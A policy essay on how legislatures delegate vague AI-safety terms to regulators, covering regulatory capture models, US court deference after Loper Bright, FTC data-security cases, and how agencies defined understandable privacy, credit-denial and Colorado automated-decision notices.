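McCarty (2013), in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, examines that problem in finance after the 2008 crisis, when Congress chose to strengthen the agencies supervising the big banks rather than break up the banks or leave them alone. In a blog post introducing an early version, *New Working Paper* (2011), McCarty argues that where policymaking is complex, policy will tend to favour the regulated industry. As Moss and Carpenter explain in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, even a regulator who cares only about the public needs information that businesses hold, and businesses can use this to their advantage. But the public may still be better off with this kind of regulation than if the government banned the activity or left it unregulated.

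The same invented numbers, which are much simpler than McCarty's model, can illustrate both halves of this. Suppose the agency can't learn anything by itself. The industry knows the right value and will share what it knows, but its advice moves the rule to a distance c on the lax side of the legislature's ideal. The agency still prefers a rule 1 point laxer than the legislature does.

| Who sets the rule | Loss to the legislature | Loss to the agency, by its own goals |
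|---|---|---|
| Legislature, fixed rule at 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Agency, guessing | 4 | 3 |
| Agency with industry advice, c = 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Agency with industry advice, c = 2 | 4 | 1 |

At c = 1.5, the legislature gets a rule that is always too lax but still better than the one it would write itself. At c = 2, the rule is worse than its own, yet the agency still takes the advice because it loses 1 by listening and 3 by guessing. The legislature's break-even point is about 1.73, while the agency keeps listening until c reaches about 2.73. Between those values, listening serves the agency's goals, but the legislature should have written the rule itself. An agency with exactly the legislature's goals would stop listening at 1.73, so a difference in goals that would be tolerable in an expert agency is more dangerous in one that depends on advice.

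Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture from strong capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but the public still gains from it, whereas under strong capture the public would be better off with no regulation or with a complete replacement. If the fixed rule is the replacement, c = 1.5 roughly corresponds to weak capture and c = 2 to strong capture, though neither counts as capture unless the industry intended the shift. They suspect that strong capture is rare, but their evidence comes from fields such as drugs, mining and transport, where agencies have had decades to build expertise, so it gives limited reassurance about a new AI office.

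Keeping companies away from the agency does not help the legislature when c = 2, because the legislature also loses 4 if the agency guesses. Tai makes the general point in *Harnessing Industry Influence* that companies pay to produce information partly because they expect to gain from influencing the rule, so shielding an agency from them also deprives it of what they know.

Limiting the range of rules an agency can set works better. Epstein and O'Halloran give the example of a statute that lets an agency set farm price supports only between 60 and 90 per cent of a benchmark. If the legislature in the worked example forbids any rule laxer than 4 and the industry's advice stays the same, the expected loss at c = 2 falls from 4 to about 2.2, which is lower than under the fixed rule. The floor blocks the laxest rules but lets the agency be stricter when the facts justify it. To choose the floor,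 the legislature needs only a rough idea of the range of sensible answers. The July text of the FRONTIER Act restricts discretion in the opposite direction, since its one-way thresholds let the official exempt more companies but not cover more.

Wallach's review *What Is Regulatory Capture?* explains that companies in McCarty's model earn "expertise rents", a return on knowing what the regulator doesn't, and that a legislature may end up preferring an agency sympathetic to the industry. McCarty's later model, in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), suggests why. In that model, the agency learns only by watching how a company regulates itself. If the agency's goals differ from the company's, the company invests less in self-regulation because it fears that the agency will exploit the investment. For instance, an AI developer that builds a much better test for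 bioweapons knowledge also shows a strict regulator what to demand of it. If a strict agency learned nothing for this reason, the legislature's loss would be 3, compared with 2.25 under a friendlier agency that received advice at c = 1.5. Legal powers to demand documents would help the strict agency, but it still couldn't obtain a test that the developer never built.

Wallach doubts two assumptions behind the 2013 results: that anyone who spends enough can accurately predict a regulation's effects, and that companies fully understand the social costs of their own behaviour. The second is especially doubtful in AI, where developers keep discovering what their models can do after training them. Suppose the industry's knowledge removes only two-thirds of the uncertainty in the example. Advice at c = 1.5 then gives the legislature a loss of 2.25 plus a remaining 1, or 3.25 in total, so the fixed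 rule is better.

The example also makes a generous assumption, that the agency knows how much the advice shifts its decisions. In *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*, Hakenes and Schnabel model banks that argue against tighter regulation before a regulator who may not understand the argument. A regulator who doesn't understand won't admit it, for fear of harming its reputation, so it approves weak banks that it ought to restrict. An agency in that position has no point at which it stops listening to the advice. The staff who judge outside advice therefore need to be able to admit that they can't follow an argument without hurting their careers.

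### Time, delay and mistakes that can't be undone

These examples treat regulation as a single decision, but agencies can learn. Suppose an agency with b = 1 starts with a 20% chance of learning the facts, and the chance rises by 10 percentage points each year. The legislature's losses are 3.4, 3.1, 2.8, 2.5 and 2.2, which total 14 over five years, against 15 for the fixed rule. So an agency can be worth setting up even if it does worse than the fixed rule in its first two years. But improvement isn't guaranteed, because even an agency that hires steadily might find that its rules become too complex for its staff. *Complexity and the Reform Process* (Foarta and Morelli, 2021) models reform over time and finds that when people expect complex reforms to be the right ones but doubt the bureaucracy's capacity, policy can fall into a trap of ever greater complexity.

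Delay favours the fixed rule, which can start at once. Suppose the loss is 8 a year with no rule and 3 a year with the fixed rule, and the agency takes two years to write a rule that reduces it to 2.25 a year. Over ten years, the total loss is 34 under delegation and 30 under the fixed rule. The legislature could reduce it to 24 by enacting its own rough rule and letting the agency replace it when ready. These totals would change if a court struck down the agency's rule. Huber and McCarty's model includes courts only as one of the forces that may pull policy back towards the legislature, but a court that throws out a rule may leave nothing in its place.

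The squared loss also treats a rule that is 2 points too strict as being as bad as one that is 2 points too lax. This may be reasonable for paperwork, but a developer can recover from an unnecessary three-month delay, whereas nobody can recall stolen model weights. Half of the fixed rule's expected loss of 3 comes from being too lax and half from being too strict, while all of the 2.25 under industry advice comes from being too lax. If lax errors count double, the two arrangements tie at 4.5. If they count triple, the expected loss is 6 under the fixed rule and 6.75 under industry advice, and the legislature could improve its own rule further by making it stricter than 5. The case for relying on industry's knowledge is therefore weakest for the risks that led legislators to regulate frontier AI. Because an agency can't learn much from a mistake it can make only once, the prospect of learning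 over time doesn't strengthen the case for these risks either.

### Legislators may know even less

All of this assumes that legislators know the right answer lies between 2 and 8, and that they can choose 5 despite pressure from everyone who wants a 3. Epstein and O'Halloran doubt that Congress does this well. An agency can run tests and gather data in a way that 535 members and their staff can't. Committee members also have less reason to become experts because the full chamber may rewrite their work, while an agency's rule can take effect without a vote in Congress.

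Their best example is the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930, which set tariffs in such numerical detail that it left agencies little to decide. Congress let the industries supply most of the numbers. In the worked example, if lobbying makes the fixed rule 1 point laxer and legislators learn nothing in return, their loss rises from 3 to 4, the same as their loss from an agency that follows industry advice at c = 2. Tai's *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators* goes further. In Tai's model, an agency's policy preferences let it get better information from an outside party than political leaders could. Delegation can then protect the public from the capture of elected officials.

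Barring Congress from delegating to an agency wouldn't make its members better informed or more willing to make hard choices. The legal scholar David Schoenbrod, whom Epstein and O'Halloran set out to answer, argues that Congress could find the time to write detailed laws if it wanted to, and that members delegate to avoid blame. He may be right about the motive, but members who want to avoid blame could also write an evasive statute, or copy what companies already do, as New York and California largely did with frontier AI frameworks.

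His argument is stronger for choices that don't depend on technical knowledge. An agency with a few good engineers could learn more than legislators will about how often a safeguard fails against a determined attacker. But engineers have no special claim to decide how much risk the public should bear. A member of Congress who has never seen a model evaluation can still decide that a 9 per cent chance of 10,000 deaths is too high, and write a lower limit into the statute.

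## How far will courts let an agency define a vague term?

An agency's definition holds only if it survives a lawsuit, and frontier developers can afford good lawyers to bring one. US courts will let an agency choose among reasonable definitions if the legislature gave it that choice. But judges decide for themselves whether the legislature did so, and what the rest of the statute means.

### Judges read the statute themselves

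From 1984 to 2024, federal judges followed a test set in *Chevron*, a case about air pollution. The Clean Air Act regulated each "stationary source" of pollution, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to let states treat all the equipment at one plant as a single source. The Supreme Court ruled that when a statute was silent or ambiguous, judges had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if they would have read it differently.

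In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency merely because a statute is ambiguous. Fishing companies had challenged a rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. Six justices held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to decide all questions of law, so a judge must find the best reading of the statute. The majority reasoned that many ambiguities are accidental and so are not evidence of whom Congress wanted to resolve them. It applied the same rule to technical subjects, because the parties to such cases know the subject and can explain it to the judge. This does little to help a thinly staffed AI agency, since developers will probably file the best-informed briefs.

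The ruling may have changed fewer results than its critics feared. *After Chevron* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) points out that the old test mattered only when a court disagreed with an agency's reading but still found it reasonable. Desai, in *Loper Bright as Jurisprudence*, calls the decision an "expressive act" that asserted the judges' independence. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, which covers the first 14 months, describes an emerging consensus that the effect on outcomes has been muted. The ruling may affect AI agencies more than others, though, because the justices left standing the older rulings that had upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron*, and no AI safety statute has such rulings behind it.

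Officials can also use the decision to discard their predecessors' definitions. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed dropping a long-standing definition of "harm" to endangered species, arguing that it was not the best reading of the statute. Stevenson (2026), in *Trump bets Chevron's fall lets him rewrite rules for imperiled wildlife*, reported that this rollback, one of the administration's biggest on the environment, is at risk if the courts disagree. Under *Chevron*, one administration could replace another's permissible reading with its own. Now, if a court accepts a reading as the best one, a later administration will usually need Congress to change it.

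### "Reasonable steps" and "model weights"

The Supreme Court left Congress ample room to delegate authority deliberately. Congress can tell an agency to define a term, or let it fill in the details of a statutory scheme. It can also let an agency regulate within the limits of a word that "leaves agencies with flexibility", such as the majority's examples, "appropriate" and "reasonable". The judge then decides the limits of the delegated authority and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them.

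Suppose the agency interprets the earlier hypothetical duty to take "reasonable steps to prevent theft of model weights" as requiring two employees to approve any copying, and a developer argues that one employee and a good log would be just as safe. The court would ask whether the agency's choice was within its powers and well reasoned, and the agency would have a good chance of winning. If the agency also declared that "model weights" include a rival model trained on the original's outputs, the judge would decide that question independently, because it concerns what a term means. The agency would probably lose, even if its policy was excellent, because imitating a model's answers is different from copying its weights.

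An open standard looks safer for an agency than an undefined technical noun, but only if the statute gives the agency some power over the standard. In the Supreme Court's examples, the flexible word describes the agency's own task, as when Congress told the EPA to regulate power plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary". In AI laws, the flexible word often describes the company's duty instead. If a statute only tells developers to take reasonable care and lets an agency sue them, a judge or jury decides what was reasonable, and the agency can only argue its view as a party to the case.

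Courts limit how far an agency can take even a flexible word. The phrase about flexibility comes from a 2015 case that the EPA lost. The agency had decided, without considering cost, that regulating power plants was "appropriate", and five justices held that the word required it to consider cost. An AI agency that set a daily cap on outgoing data without considering how the cap would affect the developer's service could lose for the same reason.

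A technical noun can be the safest term if Congress tells the agency to define it. The Supreme Court has given the example of a law that requires nuclear companies to report any defect that might cause a "substantial safety hazard", a phrase Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define. The July text of the FRONTIER Act comes close to this for "substantial modification", because it requires the Under Secretary to issue criteria. It leaves "benefits" undefined, so a judge might well decide whether a developer's profits count towards the benefits that must outweigh catastrophic risk. Drafters who want the agency to decide could add a short clause saying so.

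### What an agency's opinion is worth

When judges interpret a statute themselves, they may still give weight to the agency's view. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), the weight depends on how thorough the agency was, how well it reasoned and whether it has been consistent, since these factors give its view "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". In *Loper Bright*, the majority kept this rule and added that an interpretation is especially useful if the agency issued it around the time the statute passed and has kept to it since. An interpretation also carries more weight when it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

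A new AI office that waits three years to hire experts before interpreting a vague term loses the weight courts give to early interpretations. If it interprets the term without them, it may later have to change its position and lose the weight given to consistency. The office could publish early interpretations of terms whose meaning is unlikely to change, such as who counts as an employee, and use its rulemaking powers to define terms that depend on the latest models.

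Courts can defer somewhat more to an agency when it interprets its own rule. Suppose the rule says "two employees" and the agency explains that they must be on different teams. Under a 2019 Supreme Court decision, a court may still defer to that explanation if the rule is truly ambiguous and the explanation draws on the agency's expertise. That could change. Law360's *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?* describes a Supreme Court case about deference to the US Sentencing Commission's reading of its own guidelines. Justice Neil Gorsuch feared that a ruling for deference would blow a "pretty big hole" in the Court's recent decisions, though the other justices seemed less worried.

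### Questions too big for a vague word

Courts are less willing to let an agency rely on a vague term when it claims a power of great economic and political significance. Under the major questions doctrine, they expect Congress to grant such a power clearly. The Supreme Court, quoting earlier cases, has said that Congress rarely grants extraordinary power through "modest words" or "vague terms". In 2022 it applied the doctrine to a phrase at least as open-ended as "reasonable steps", ruling that the EPA could not rely on "best system of emission reduction" to move the country's electricity generation away from coal.

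In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a president's emergency power to "regulate" imports does not include imposing tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. This split makes it hard to predict how much difference the doctrine would make in a case about AI.

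An agency could probably use "reasonable steps to prevent theft" to require logs, approvals and limits on outgoing data. It would be much less likely to succeed if it used the same words to ban the training of any model above a certain size, even if it believed that no such model could be kept secure. The stronger the safety measure, the more clearly Congress has to authorise it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power meets this requirement better than its general duties do, because it expressly allows the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a model.

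### Can Congress hand over this much?

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so Congress must provide an "intelligible principle" to guide the agencies it empowers. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes under this nondelegation doctrine only twice, both times in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025). The doctrine is therefore probably less dangerous for open-ended AI laws than it sounds.

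In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court again upheld a law that gave an agency a vague instruction. Phone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, and the statute tells the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect enough to be "sufficient". Six justices held that this word sets both a minimum and a maximum, given how much the statute says about whom the fund serves and which services it subsidises. They also accepted that the subsidised services are an "evolving level" that the agency updates as technology advances. The same reasoning could support an AI law that told an agency to keep its security requirements up to date. However, the justices repeated that Congress must give more guidance when a power affects the whole economy than when it covers a narrow technical matter, so an instruction to "make AI safe" would be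 more likely to be struck down than one to "prevent theft of model weights".

The challengers also objected that a private company calculates the fund's projected costs and revenues. The Supreme Court rejected this objection because the FCC appoints the company's board, can revise its figures and makes the final decision. The Court contrasted this arrangement with a 1936 case in which a statute let some coal producers set rules for the rest of their industry. Under this reasoning, the FRONTIER Act's independent verification organisations are permissible as long as they only advise. If Commerce wrote rules that made their recommendations binding without review by the department, a developer would have a serious constitutional argument against those rules.

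The Yale blog Notice & Comment suggests that the justices have lost interest in reviving the nondelegation doctrine because the major questions doctrine and the end of *Chevron* already address their concerns. If so, a vague AI statute would probably survive a nondelegation challenge, and later legal challenges will be about how the agency uses the statute.

### Deference to technical judgement

Judges still defer much more to agencies on facts and predictions. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. A federal board had written more than 3,600 pages on its environmental effects, but an appeals court wanted more about the extra drilling and refining the railway might cause. The Supreme Court reversed. Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration* quotes Justice Brett Kavanaugh's complaint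 that construction had still not begun, though the board had approved the line in December 2021.

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the statute required a "detailed" statement. Glicksman (2025) explains that the Court treated the meaning of "detailed" as a question for judges, but the amount of detail a particular report needs as mainly a matter of fact and agency discretion. The Court said judges should be at their "most deferential" towards scientific judgements and predictions, and should not interfere with choices inside a "broad zone of reasonableness". The National Law Review sees no conflict with *Loper Bright*, because that case is about what the law means, while *Seven County* is about applying it to facts that experts understand better than judges do.

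This should help an AI agency defend an estimate of how often a safeguard fails. *Baltimore Gas* should help too. In that 1983 case, the justices let nuclear regulators assume that permanently stored waste would release no radiation, although nobody could be sure. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Seven County v. Eagle County* notes that the Court cited the case as settled law. But the railway case involved a purely procedural statute, which required the board to study harm but not to prevent it, and judges may look harder at a rule that costs a developer $100 million.

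Glicksman objects that Congress passed the environmental statute partly because it feared some agencies were at risk of capture. A judge who defers to an expert agency's forecast will also defer to a captured agency's forecast if it looks equally professional. A new AI office's forecasts may not look professional enough to receive that deference.

### The record a weak agency has to build

To get this deference, an agency has to explain its decision. Federal judges set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and they judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave when issuing it, so government lawyers can't supply new ones later. In a 1983 case about car safety, the Supreme Court rejected the repeal of a requirement for automatic seat belts or airbags because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone.

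A court can suspend a rule because the agency didn't adequately answer a single comment. In June 2024, five Supreme Court justices voted to suspend an EPA plan to reduce ozone that drifts between states. The EPA had calculated the plan's limits for 23 states, and critics had asked whether those limits would still make sense if some states dropped out. The majority thought the EPA had not adequately answered. The plan was suspended even though the EPA has thousands of scientists and engineers and four justices thought its answer was good enough.

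Suppose a ten-person AI office proposes the daily cap on outgoing data and receives 400 pages of measurements from a developer and a warning from a security researcher about the fifty machines. The office has to understand both comments, explain what it accepts and connect its final number to evidence in the record, but it doesn't have to prove either commenter wrong beyond doubt. If it can't follow the measurements, it might raise the cap to avoid a lawsuit from the developer, which would look a lot like capture to an outsider. The researcher could also sue if the looser cap caused an injury that a court recognises, but is less likely to have the money.

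Litigation can also outlast the officials who wrote the rule. In June 2026, almost a year and a half after Joe Biden left office, the Supreme Court threw out a D.C. Circuit decision upholding his administration's gas appliance rules and sent the case back for more argument (Birle, 2026, *Supreme Court tosses DC Circuit ruling on Biden's gas appliance rules*).

What happens when an agency loses in court may soon change. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*, the government has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges may cancel a rule for everyone. If judges could protect only the company that sued, a flawed AI rule would stay in force for the others. But the rule might cover only five developers, and all five could sue.

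### Fair notice and the FTC

An agency can also skip rulemaking and enforce an open standard case by case. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has done this with data security under a general ban on "unfair" business practices. A practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. Companies have objected that they cannot know in advance what this standard requires of their computer systems.

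In 2015, the hotel company Wyndham lost its argument that it lacked fair notice of the data security the law required. Hackers had broken into its systems three times and stolen card details from more than 600,000 customers. The FTC alleged that Wyndham stored card numbers in readable text and allowed easily guessed passwords. A federal appeals court let the case proceed, holding that Wyndham was entitled to notice that its conduct could break the statute, but not to a precise list of the security measures the FTC expected. The court reasoned that Wyndham should have seen the danger at least after the second attack. The FTC's case was also helped by documents that were cheap to produce and not binding, namely a security guide for businesses and its complaints against other companies.

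In *LabMD, Inc. v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit ruled against the agency on a different question, whether its order was specific enough to enforce. An employee at LabMD, a medical laboratory, had installed a file-sharing program that exposed patients' data. The FTC ordered the company to maintain a "reasonably designed" security programme for at least 20 years. The court assumed that LabMD's poor security had been unfair, but refused to enforce the order because it imposed an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness".

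The appeals court imagined the FTC later accusing LabMD of leaving out some measure, x. The company's expert would testify that a reasonable programme doesn't need x, and the FTC's expert would testify that it does. The judge could not tell from the order who was right, so the FTC could not prove a violation by the clear and convincing evidence that contempt requires. If the judge ordered x anyway, the FTC could come back for y and then z, until the judge was running the company's computer department. Each violation could cost LabMD up to $41,484, or that much per day if it continued.

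An open standard can therefore support a case about past conduct and still be too vague for an order about future conduct. The Eleventh Circuit suggested that it would have accepted a narrow order to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs. It also noted that the FTC may issue rules that "define with specificity" what is unfair. Both options require the agency to know which measures matter, and an agency with little technical capacity does not. The decision binds only federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Inside Privacy's *Eleventh Circuit LabMD Decision Potentially Limits FTC’s Remedial Powers* also points out that the judges did not discuss the FTC's long-standing practice of writing orders broader than the original violation. Even so, the FTC began to write more specific security orders.

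The FTC is now relying on the same general power in its inquiry into AI companies. Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify.

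The request for marketing materials may matter most, because the FTC can also punish deception. It can show that a company misdescribed its safeguards by comparing a statement with the facts. To show that the safeguards were unfairly weak, it has to establish what adequate ones would have been, and an order to fix them would have to describe those in detail. Congress deliberately left the FTC to develop the meaning of "unfair", which helps the agency because that looks like the kind of delegation that survives *Loper Bright*. But after the FTC tried in 1978 to ban advertising to children as unfair, Congress shut the agency down for several days by refusing to fund it, as the Eleventh Circuit recounts, and then limited its powers.

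### State courts and the EU

*Loper Bright* interprets a federal statute, so it doesn't control how state judges review state agencies. Florida, Arizona and Wisconsin had already told their courts to stop deferring to agencies on questions of law. New York's courts still defer when interpreting a term requires an agency's special knowledge, but not when it only requires a plain reading of the statute. If DIGIT, the state's new AI office, defined what it means to use a model "extensively internally", its definition could plausibly get more deference than a federal agency's would. California's courts defer strongly to rules an agency makes under delegated lawmaking power and give varying weight to its other interpretations.

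New York has its own limit on agency rulemaking. In 1987 its highest court struck down a health council's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because legislators had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the issue. A developer would surely cite that case if DIGIT tried to set a minimum level of safety, since the final RAISE Act dropped the ban on deploying models that create an "unreasonable risk". Rules about what a report must contain would be much easier to defend.

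In *Meroni* (1958), the EU's top court held that European institutions may give outside bodies clearly defined executive powers but not wide discretion over policy. Later rulings relaxed this limit somewhat for EU agencies. It does not apply to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, but even the Commission cannot use its delegated powers to change the essential elements of a law. Harmonised standards are harder to classify, because private bodies write them and companies may choose not to follow them. In *James Elliott* (2016), the court held that such standards form part of EU law and that it can interpret them. If a standards committee defines "appropriate" accuracy for a high-risk AI system, the court may therefore have the final say on how to interpret that definition.

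## How have agencies defined "reasonably understandable"?

A legally sound definition of "reasonably understandable" can still fail to produce notices that people understand. In 2000, US financial regulators defined how clear a bank's privacy notice had to be. The definition gave them little trouble in court, but most customers still couldn't follow the notices. The regulators needed another nine years, and a lot of testing on ordinary people, to produce a form that worked better.

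### Bank privacy notices

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires financial companies to tell customers how they share personal information and to let customers opt out of some sharing. The notice must be "clear and conspicuous". The agencies enforcing the Act defined that phrase as "reasonably understandable" and "designed to call attention to the nature and significance of the information".

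That replaced one open standard with another, so the agencies added examples. A company could make a notice understandable by using short sentences, everyday words and the active voice, and by avoiding legal terms and double negatives. It could call attention to the content with plain headings, wide margins and a readable typeface. The agencies also published sample clauses, and most agencies treated a company as complying if it copied the right ones. The advice was sensible and required no technical expertise to write, but several of the tips applied only "whenever possible".

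Companies apparently found it possible less often than the agencies had hoped. Hochhauser, in *Lost in the Fine Print*, scored 60 of the notices with the Flesch reading ease formula, which is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Text that averages 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores about 65, which counts as "standard", while text that averages 30 words and 1.7 syllables scores about 33. The 60 notices scored between 24 and 47, so even the most readable one was "difficult". But the formula measures only sentence and word length. "We share data with firms we own" scores over 100, yet a reader may still not know why a bank would do that or whether to object.

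In 2004, six of the agencies hired a design firm, Kleimann Communication Group, to find out what readers did understand. The firm's *Evolution of a Prototype Financial Privacy Notice* (2006) describes eight rounds of testing with 66 people over a year. Two focus groups of ten discussed what they knew about privacy notices and what put them off reading them. Seven people then gave their preferences on wording and order, and four took part in a trial run. In the last five rounds, 35 people in five cities worked through draft notices one at a time while researchers watched where they got stuck. The designers revised the draft after each round.

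The designers found that missing context was a bigger problem than sentence length. Most people did not know how or why banks shared information, and without that context they understood "virtually nothing" of the details. A bank could have followed every drafting tip from 2000 and still confused its customers, and cutting the background to shorten the notice would have confused them more. The new design began with a short explanation, followed by a table of seven reasons any financial company can share information. For each reason, the table shows whether this bank shares information and whether the customer can stop it. The designers also tried the same content as prose, which worked far less well.

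The table also let people compare banks, which no bank could have made possible by improving its own notice. Comparing them requires a common layout, which only the agencies, or the industry acting together, could set.

Congress then told the agencies, in Section 728 of the Financial Services Regulatory Relief Act of 2006, to develop a model form that was comprehensible and succinct and made comparison easy. It also made the form a safe harbour, meaning that the law treats using it as compliance. In March 2007 the agencies proposed Kleimann's prototype, according to the Federal Trade Commission's project history, *Financial Privacy*.

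The responses of 66 people can show why a notice confuses readers but not how often it would confuse the public, so in 2008 the agencies paid for a survey in shopping malls. *Consumer Comprehension of Financial Privacy Notices* (Levy and Hastak, 2008) analysed the survey, which compared the prototype with three other notices, including one assembled from the agencies' own sample clauses. The prototype did best overall. The law firm Proskauer took the results as confirmation that some existing notices were "largely ineffective" at helping people make rational decisions. The agencies later phased out their sample clauses, which had given legal protection to companies that copied them for almost a decade, even though readers found the wording hard to understand.

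Eight agencies issued the final form in November 2009. *Financial Privacy Rule*, a later version of the project history, notes that companies may choose whether to use the form, and that those that do get the safe harbour. A bank could therefore fill in two pages instead of working to an uncertain standard, and an examiner could check the result in minutes.

This is an encouraging precedent for an agency with few experts. The agencies didn't know how to write a clear notice, but they could pay for that expertise. They also didn't know what customers would understand, but banks had no better access to that information. However, the tests only measured whether people understood a notice's description of a bank's sharing, and could not show whether that description was truthful.

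### Reasons for refusing credit

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant, at least on request, a statement of the "specific reasons". The Federal Reserve spelled out what that phrase requires in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over in 2011. A lender must state the principal reasons, and citing "internal standards or policies" or a failure to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

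For many years lenders mostly used scorecards, which award points for each factor and add them up. The commentary accepts two ways of finding the main reason for a low score. A lender may look for the factor on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. With invented numbers and a pass mark of 100, the two methods can disagree:

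| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 45 | 60 |
| Existing debts | 30 | 37 | 45 |
| Length of employment | 10 | 20 | 18 |
| Total | 80 | 102 | 123 |

The applicant's biggest shortfall is 10 points for length of employment when compared with people who just passed, and 20 points for payment history when compared with everyone. Both answers are easy to read and correctly describe the scorecard, but the first suggests staying in the job and the second suggests paying bills on time. The regulator accepted either comparison, along with any other method that gives substantially similar results. It could do this with little technical skill because anyone with the scorecard can check the subtraction.

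Machine-learning models don't usually add up points in this way, since the effect of one factor can depend on several others. In a May 2022 circular, the CFPB said that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also warned about software that works out the reasons after a decision. Such software only approximates the model, so the lender must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. A second circular, in September 2023, dealt with lenders who tick the nearest reason on the CFPB's sample form. For example, if a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

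Both circulars are only guidance, and the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice in May 2025. Withdrawing these two would help lenders little, because the statute requires specific reasons and the regulation bans vague ones. Lenders would have some more room to dispute how accurate an approximation must be, which is the most important question for complex models and the one on which the binding text is least clear.

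### Colorado's rule for automated decisions

Colorado has extended this kind of duty well beyond credit. *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, replaced a 2024 AI law that never took effect. It covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care, public benefits and financial services. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to send them "a plain language description" of the decision and the system's role in it.

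The legislature left the details to the attorney general, who must adopt rules by 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin. The rules may include standards for describing the system's role in a way that is "reasonably understandable to a consumer". The attorney general's consumer protection section wrote the draft rules and published them on 11 August as the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026).

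The draft's standard for understandability resembles the federal rule of 2000. It requires plain, straightforward language without technical or legal jargon, and at least 12-point type on anything posted. Companies must also take account of the recipient's "vulnerabilities or unique characteristics", which a lender sending thousands of notices a month will usually know nothing about. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) explains that the rules should make notices clear, accessible and understandable, but does not mention testing any on readers. The department had hardly any time to do so, because the deadline was seven and a half months after the governor's signature. Kleimann's designers took 16 months to develop one form for one industry.

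The department borrowed its requirements for giving reasons from credit law. A company must give the principal reasons "with specificity", and citing its "internal standards or policies" is not enough, as under Regulation B. Under the draft, a company also breaks the law if it cannot accurately explain the principal reasons why the system influenced the decision. This provision closely follows the CFPB's 2022 circular, but a rule would be binding. Copying is a good strategy for a short-staffed office because lenders and courts already know the language.

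The draft's examples set a lower standard than its text does. A statement that a decision rested on the applicant's "health condition information" counts as specific enough, though it doesn't reveal which condition mattered or how. That statement would probably fail under the CFPB's reasoning about purchasing history. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed by graduate student Kerry Thornhill, asks for reasons specific to the decision, since people can't challenge a ground they can't identify.

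### One refused loan

Suppose a person applies to a Colorado lender for a $15,000 personal loan, and a machine-learning model scores the applicant at 54 out of 100. On 1 March 2027, an employee refuses the application after looking at the score and the file.

The lender first has to decide whether the model materially influenced the refusal. Under the statute, the score must have been more than a trivial factor and must have affected the outcome. The employee might insist that the file alone would have led to the same answer, which is hard to disprove. A revised draft of 6 October addresses this by presuming influence in some cases. According to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the presumption applies if the score concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it.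 The lender can rebut the presumption with evidence such as an independent review of the file.

Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation and penalises accurate tools, since a good model and a good reviewer will often agree. This is true, but the department cannot observe why an employee reached a decision, while the lender can keep notes. Without the presumption, a company could avoid the law by having someone sign off on every score.

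The lender then has until 31 March to send its notice. Federal law already requires a notice for a refused loan, so the August draft lets the lender use that one, but the lender must add a link to more information about the system and an explanation of the applicant's rights. The main reasons for the refusal still come from the federal notice, perhaps "length of employment" and "excessive obligations in relation to income".

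The link must immediately show the applicant the model's name, version and developer, and the kinds of data it used. The August draft requires the lender to name every source of the data, including whoever originally supplied a data broker. Crenshaw calls this infeasible and wants to let lenders name categories such as "public records" instead. The law mentions "types, categories, and sources", so requiring sources seems a fair reading, though tracing them through several brokers could be a lot of work. An applicant who finds a mistake can ask the lender to correct it, but has no right to correct the score itself. The applicant can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision where this is commercially reasonable.

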